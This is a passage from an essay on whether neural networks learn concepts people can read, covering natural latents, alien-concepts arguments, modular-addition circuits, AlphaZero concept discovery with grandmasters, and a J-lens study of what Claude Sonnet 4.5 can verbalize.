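The theorems concern what one latent determines about another, and they don't show that people and AI systems will use natural latents. Wentworth and Lorell expect many kinds of minds to do so. A natural latent is the smallest variable that explains the link between the parts, which suits a system that can pass on only limited information. It is also the largest variable that each part contains by itself, which suits a system that must not depend on any single input. They present this expectation as an intuition, and it wasn't the main question of their paper.

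The guarantee also requires that Alice and Bob make the same predictions about the two parts of the world. People and an AI system may do so for everyday objects. But the condition fails when the system predicts something much better than any person can, which is also when an unfamiliar concept is most likely.

Even when the theorem applies, translation may be hard. Bob could store the temperature in a scrambled code. Alice's latent would still be a function of his, but a linear probe might not find the temperature. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that agents would have to work hard to find out which words refer to which latents.

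Wentworth and Lorell also cite evidence that convergence is common in practice. Babies can learn a word from a handful of examples, so they must already have narrowed down what it could mean. This is good evidence that people share concepts with one another, but people also share a type of brain. For convergence between AI systems, they cite the Platonic hypothesis paper, whose results now seem to support a narrower claim about which inputs are neighbours. They also point to the many human-interpretable features that researchers have found in networks. But researchers tend to notice the features they can interpret, so a list of these doesn't show how much they have missed.

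### Alien concepts and other senses

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the risks of AI, argues that an advanced AI system's thoughts would probably be so alien that people would understand little of them even if they could see them. Convergence doesn't refute this argument and could even make the problem worse. If the best way to represent chemistry were beyond human understanding, the strongest models might all find it and agree with one another while their representations became less like ours.

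Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, also argue against the view that larger models will automatically come to share our concepts. They accept that the gap between human and machine concepts may have seemed to narrow while machines were catching up with people, but they expect it to widen again as systems surpass people.

However, greater ability doesn't always require new concepts. A calculator multiplies faster than any person without using any concept that people lack. A system supports the alien-concepts argument only if it outperforms people because it represents the problem differently, not just because it calculates more.

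Koepke and colleagues argue that image models and language models have overlapping perceptual worlds instead of a single picture of reality. They draw on the biologist Jakob von Uexküll, who held that every organism lives in its own perceptual world, or Umwelt. A tick perceives its surroundings through warmth, for example, and a bat through echoes. They also cite the psychologist James Gibson, who proposed that perception depends on what an organism can do in its environment, and Wittgenstein's remark that we couldn't understand a lion even if it could talk.

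Under Yudkowsky's argument, strong models could agree closely with one another but not with people. The Umwelt argument implies that models with different inputs and tasks won't fully agree even with one another. The results from large galleries fit the Umwelt argument better, because image and language models shared few close neighbours there.

Neither argument shows that people couldn't read the unfamiliar concepts. We can't perceive the world as a bat does, but biologists can explain how echolocation works and predict what a bat will detect. People can also learn concepts they once lacked, as happened with many ideas in mathematics. Whether people can understand the concepts in neural networks in either of these ways is partly an empirical question, and researchers have examined a few cases in detail.

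### Addition by rotation

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock, where 9 + 5 = 2. The networks first memorised the training examples and much later learned to answer new ones, a pattern called grokking. The researchers then worked out how the trained networks calculate the answer.

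The networks add by turning numbers into rotations. To add a and b with p numbers on the clock, a network uses several frequencies, ω = 2πk/p, with a different whole number k for each. For each frequency it does the following:

1. It represents a as a point on a circle, (cos ωa, sin ωa), and does the same for b.
2. It combines the two points with identities such as cos ω(a + b) = cos ωa cos ωb − sin ωa sin ωb.
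3. It scores each possible answer c by cos ω(a + b − c), which is highest when c is correct.

One frequency may barely separate the right answer from its neighbours. With p = 113 and k = 1, the right answer scores 1 and the numbers next to it score 0.998. At k = 30, those neighbours score −0.10. The network makes the right answer stand out by adding up the scores from several frequencies.

Hardly anyone would have guessed this method, since people don't use trigonometry to add hours. Nanda and colleagues still decoded it, and confirmed their account by examining the weights and by removing individual frequencies from the calculation. The features are readable even though they differ from the ones people use for this task.

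They are also widely shared, though not every network uses them in the same way. Zhong and colleagues reported in 2023 that some networks learn a second algorithm, which they called the "pizza" in contrast to the "clock" described above. A pizza network starts from the average of the two points. On a 12-hour clock, the midpoint between 9 and 5 lies in the direction of 7, and doubling 7 gives 14, or 2. The method works poorly when the two numbers are nearly opposite each other, because their midpoint is close to the centre and gives almost no direction. The network has to rely on other frequencies for those pairs.

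Two networks can therefore both place numbers on circles and give the same answers but compute those answers differently. A researcher who has decoded a clock network could be wrong to assume that the next network works the same way.

The two algorithms may be the same at a more abstract level. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, 8 is the only number from 0 to 14 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and a remainder of 3 when divided by 5. In a pizza network with p = 59, neurons with frequency 15 respond strongly to numbers about four apart, since 59/15 is 3.93. Each frequency narrows the answer to a set of roughly evenly spaced candidates, and together the frequencies leave only one.

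*On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) also finds that these networks tend to end with a common structure, although their earlier layers can differ. It concludes that universality is likely in modular addition but doesn't extend the claim to other tasks. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) finds the same kind of features in a network that gives its answers as images. Whether all these networks share an algorithm depends on how detailed the description of the algorithm is.

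Modular addition is an unusually easy case for people to read. With p = 113, there are only 12,769 possible questions, and everyone knows the right answers. Mathematicians had also developed Fourier analysis, the study of such frequencies, long before anyone trained a neural network, so they already understood the features, even though their use in this task was strange. The case shows that people can read an unfamiliar solution, but not that they could read a concept for which they had no mathematics.

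### Concepts from AlphaZero

Chess gives a harder test. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned the game by playing against itself and became much stronger than any person. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) reports that probes could read many human chess concepts from its activations. This fits the natural abstraction hypothesis well, because AlphaZero had never seen a human game and so couldn't have inherited the concepts from human players. But the probes looked only for human concepts, so they couldn't show whether AlphaZero also had concepts that people lack.

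Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for these. When AlphaZero chooses a move, it explores many possible continuations. The researchers compared the activations z⁺ along the line of play it preferred with the activations z⁻ along a worse line. For each concept, they looked for the sparsest direction v that satisfied

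v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t

Such a direction may represent something that AlphaZero is trying to increase. For plans that avoid something, the researchers reversed the inequality.

They then filtered the candidates in two ways. To check that a concept was teachable, they took an earlier version of AlphaZero that usually disagreed with the final version about the best move in positions that illustrated the concept. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates. To check that a concept was new, they tested whether directions from AlphaZero's games could reconstruct it better than directions from human games could. This removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates, so fewer than 2% of the original candidates passed both filters.

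Four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles, then took part in a study. Each solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, saw AlphaZero's preferred lines of play for those puzzles, and then solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. The researchers never named or explained the concepts.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
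| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

The overall share of correct answers, meaning those where the player chose AlphaZero's move, rose from 25% to 47%. Performance improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to attack a black piece, which provoked a pawn move that weakened the black king's defenses. It then retreated the bishop to the square the grandmaster had chosen. Because of the weakness, White could later sacrifice the queen and still come out ahead. Strong players know about provoking weaknesses and sacrificing queens, but the combination was surprising. It seems to be a new way to use ideas people already have, which makes it less alien than a concept that uses none of them.

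The gains are encouraging but uncertain. Schut and colleagues report an average improvement of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. But if each concept counts as one observation, eight gains and two losses imply a standard error of at least 0.3. The average gain would still be more than twice that. The study also had no comparison group that saw unrelated AlphaZero puzzles, so the grandmasters may simply have learned to look for stranger moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and call the study a proof of concept.

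An earlier version, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), concluded that AlphaZero's knowledge is "ultimately not beyond human grasp". This conclusion is too strong, because the study tested only concepts that another network could learn quickly. The rejected candidates may have been noise or specific to a single position, but some may have been real concepts that are hard to teach. The study also examined only AlphaZero, so it doesn't show that other chess programs share its concepts.

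The grandmasters learned from examples, and Schut and colleagues say they couldn't describe the concepts without oversimplifying them. A person may therefore learn to predict some of a model's choices before anyone can describe the concept behind them. That may be enough for games, but an auditor who wants to explain a model's behaviour to others needs a description.

### New words for machine concepts

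Hewitt and colleagues think such descriptions will require new words. If researchers find a neuron that is active for positive reviews and call it a "sentiment neuron", they may assume that the neuron matches the human idea of sentiment. A new name, such as "sentiment_M", with M for machine, would remind them that the two may differ in ways nobody has discovered yet.

A useful word also has to be at the right level of detail. A complete list of a network's calculations would be too specific to help people predict its behaviour, and a word that covered everything would be too general. Hewitt and colleagues point out that a full map of the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans* hasn't been enough to understand it in a meaningful way.

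In a first test, the researchers added new words to a language model's vocabulary and used preference data to train representations for those words, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. One word let users control the length of a response, and another made responses more varied. Both words convey human concepts to the model. A third word, "good_M", stands for the model's own idea of a good response, so people can ask for such responses and study them.

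This last word is the only one that helps people learn a machine concept. It lets them refer to the concept, but as Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge, people can do that without understanding it. They would still have to look at many responses and work out what the model rates highly. A long description can also be usable before anyone coins a word for it. The word makes the description easier to reuse but can't replace it.

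### What a language model can put into words

Language models are easier for people to read than chess programs in one respect, because some of their activity is closely tied to words. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July 2026, studies which of its internal representations a model can report. It mainly studies Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

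The researchers developed a tool called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. At each layer, they measured how a small change to the activations would affect the model's final layer, at the current token and later ones, and averaged the result over 1,000 texts. This gives a matrix J for the layer. Multiplying J by the model's output weights W gives one direction per token in the vocabulary. To read an activation list h, one calculates

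scores = softmax(W · norm(J h))

where "norm" rescales the list and softmax turns the results into probabilities. The tokens with the highest scores are the words that the activations make the model more likely to say, now or later. The researchers call the combinations of a small number of these directions the J-space.

The J-lens can reveal an idea that a model uses but never writes down. When Claude completed "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the J-lens showed the word "spider" in the middle layers. Replacing the "spider" direction with the one for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6.

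To find out how much the model's answers depend on the J-space, the researchers split a concept's representation into the part inside the J-space and the rest. They then swapped each part separately with the matching part of another concept and counted how often the model's answer changed accordingly. In one test the model named an item it had chosen, and in the other it answered questions with an unstated step, like the spider question.

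| Test | Part swapped | Share of variance | Successful swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming an item | J-space | 6–7% | 59% |
| Naming an item | Everything else | About 93% | 5% |
| Unstated step | J-space | 10–15% | 61% |
| Unstated step | Everything else | 85–90% | 28% |

In the naming test, a swap counted as successful if the new item was among the model's five most likely answers. In the other test, the new answer had to come first. So the small part the model can put into words strongly influences what it reports and this kind of reasoning. The J-space accounts for at most 10% of the variance across all activations, and about 25 of its directions are typically active at once.

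Much of what Claude does doesn't depend on the J-space. When the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" there, Claude named the wrong language for a Spanish passage but still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. In another test, Claude broke lines of text at about the right length although no count appeared in the J-space. When asked for the count, Claude gave one, and numbers then appeared there. Suppressing the strongest J-space directions hardly affected multiple-choice questions or sentiment judgements, but it greatly reduced accuracy on questions that needed several unstated steps.

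Variance doesn't measure importance, as the table shows, and representations outside the J-space can be readable by other means. When the researchers compared the J-space with SAE features, they found that the features outside it mostly concerned grammar and bookkeeping, which people can describe even if the model doesn't put them into words. The 10% figure therefore doesn't mean that people can read 10% of the model and can't read the rest.

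The words that the J-lens produces also give only a partial reading. The lens can directly name only concepts with one-token names, and it doesn't show how the concepts fit together. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" could appear in a correct thought or a confused one. At some positions the researchers couldn't make sense of the top words. They don't know whether these were noise, concepts without a one-token name, or real content they failed to recognise.

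Only that last possibility matters for alien concepts, but a tool limited to existing words is poorly suited to test it. The main experiments also used models from a single developer, so they don't show whether separately trained models express the same concepts in words.

### Unread or unreadable?

A failed attempt to read a representation is weak evidence that nobody can. A modular addition network looked like tables of numbers before researchers searched it for circles. Mathematicians have also proved that no general procedure can find the shortest description of an arbitrary pattern, so someone could always find a better description later. At most, researchers can show that a representation is unreadable to certain people with certain tools and limited time.

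Researchers would first have to show that an unreadable representation is real. The same representation should recur in separately trained models, and changing it should change each model's behaviour in a similar way. Otherwise, what looks like an alien concept could be noise, or a product of one SAE's random seed. The puzzling J-lens readouts haven't yet met these conditions.

The researchers would also have to show that the difficulty lies with people and not with the teaching materials. They could start with Schut and colleagues' first filter, which tests whether a second network can learn a concept from a set of examples. If it can, the examples contain enough information. If experts then studied the same examples for as long as they liked, with the best available explanations, and still predicted the model no better than experts who studied unrelated examples, that would be evidence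 of a concept that machines can share but people can't learn.

The five AlphaZero concepts on which the grandmasters didn't improve don't meet this standard. With only four puzzles before the lesson and four after, a player whose true success rate doubled from 25% to 50% would still show no gain about a third of the time. We would expect four or five such results among 13 concepts even if the players had learned every one.

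When people can learn a representation but not explain it, researchers could measure how much better people predict the model when given longer descriptions of the representation. If one page lets people predict the model almost as well as a hundred pages do, the representation is readable. If their predictions improve only when the description is nearly a copy of the weights, as in the rainfall example, it is unreadable for practical purposes.

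Adversarial examples are inputs with a small change, often invisible to people, that makes a network give the wrong answer. The same change often fools separately trained networks, which suggests that the networks share whatever the change exploits. Hewitt and colleagues expect that people will never be able to reason about such inputs. To test this, researchers could show people and a new network the same set of changes, along with the errors they caused, and see which better predicts the effect of a new change.
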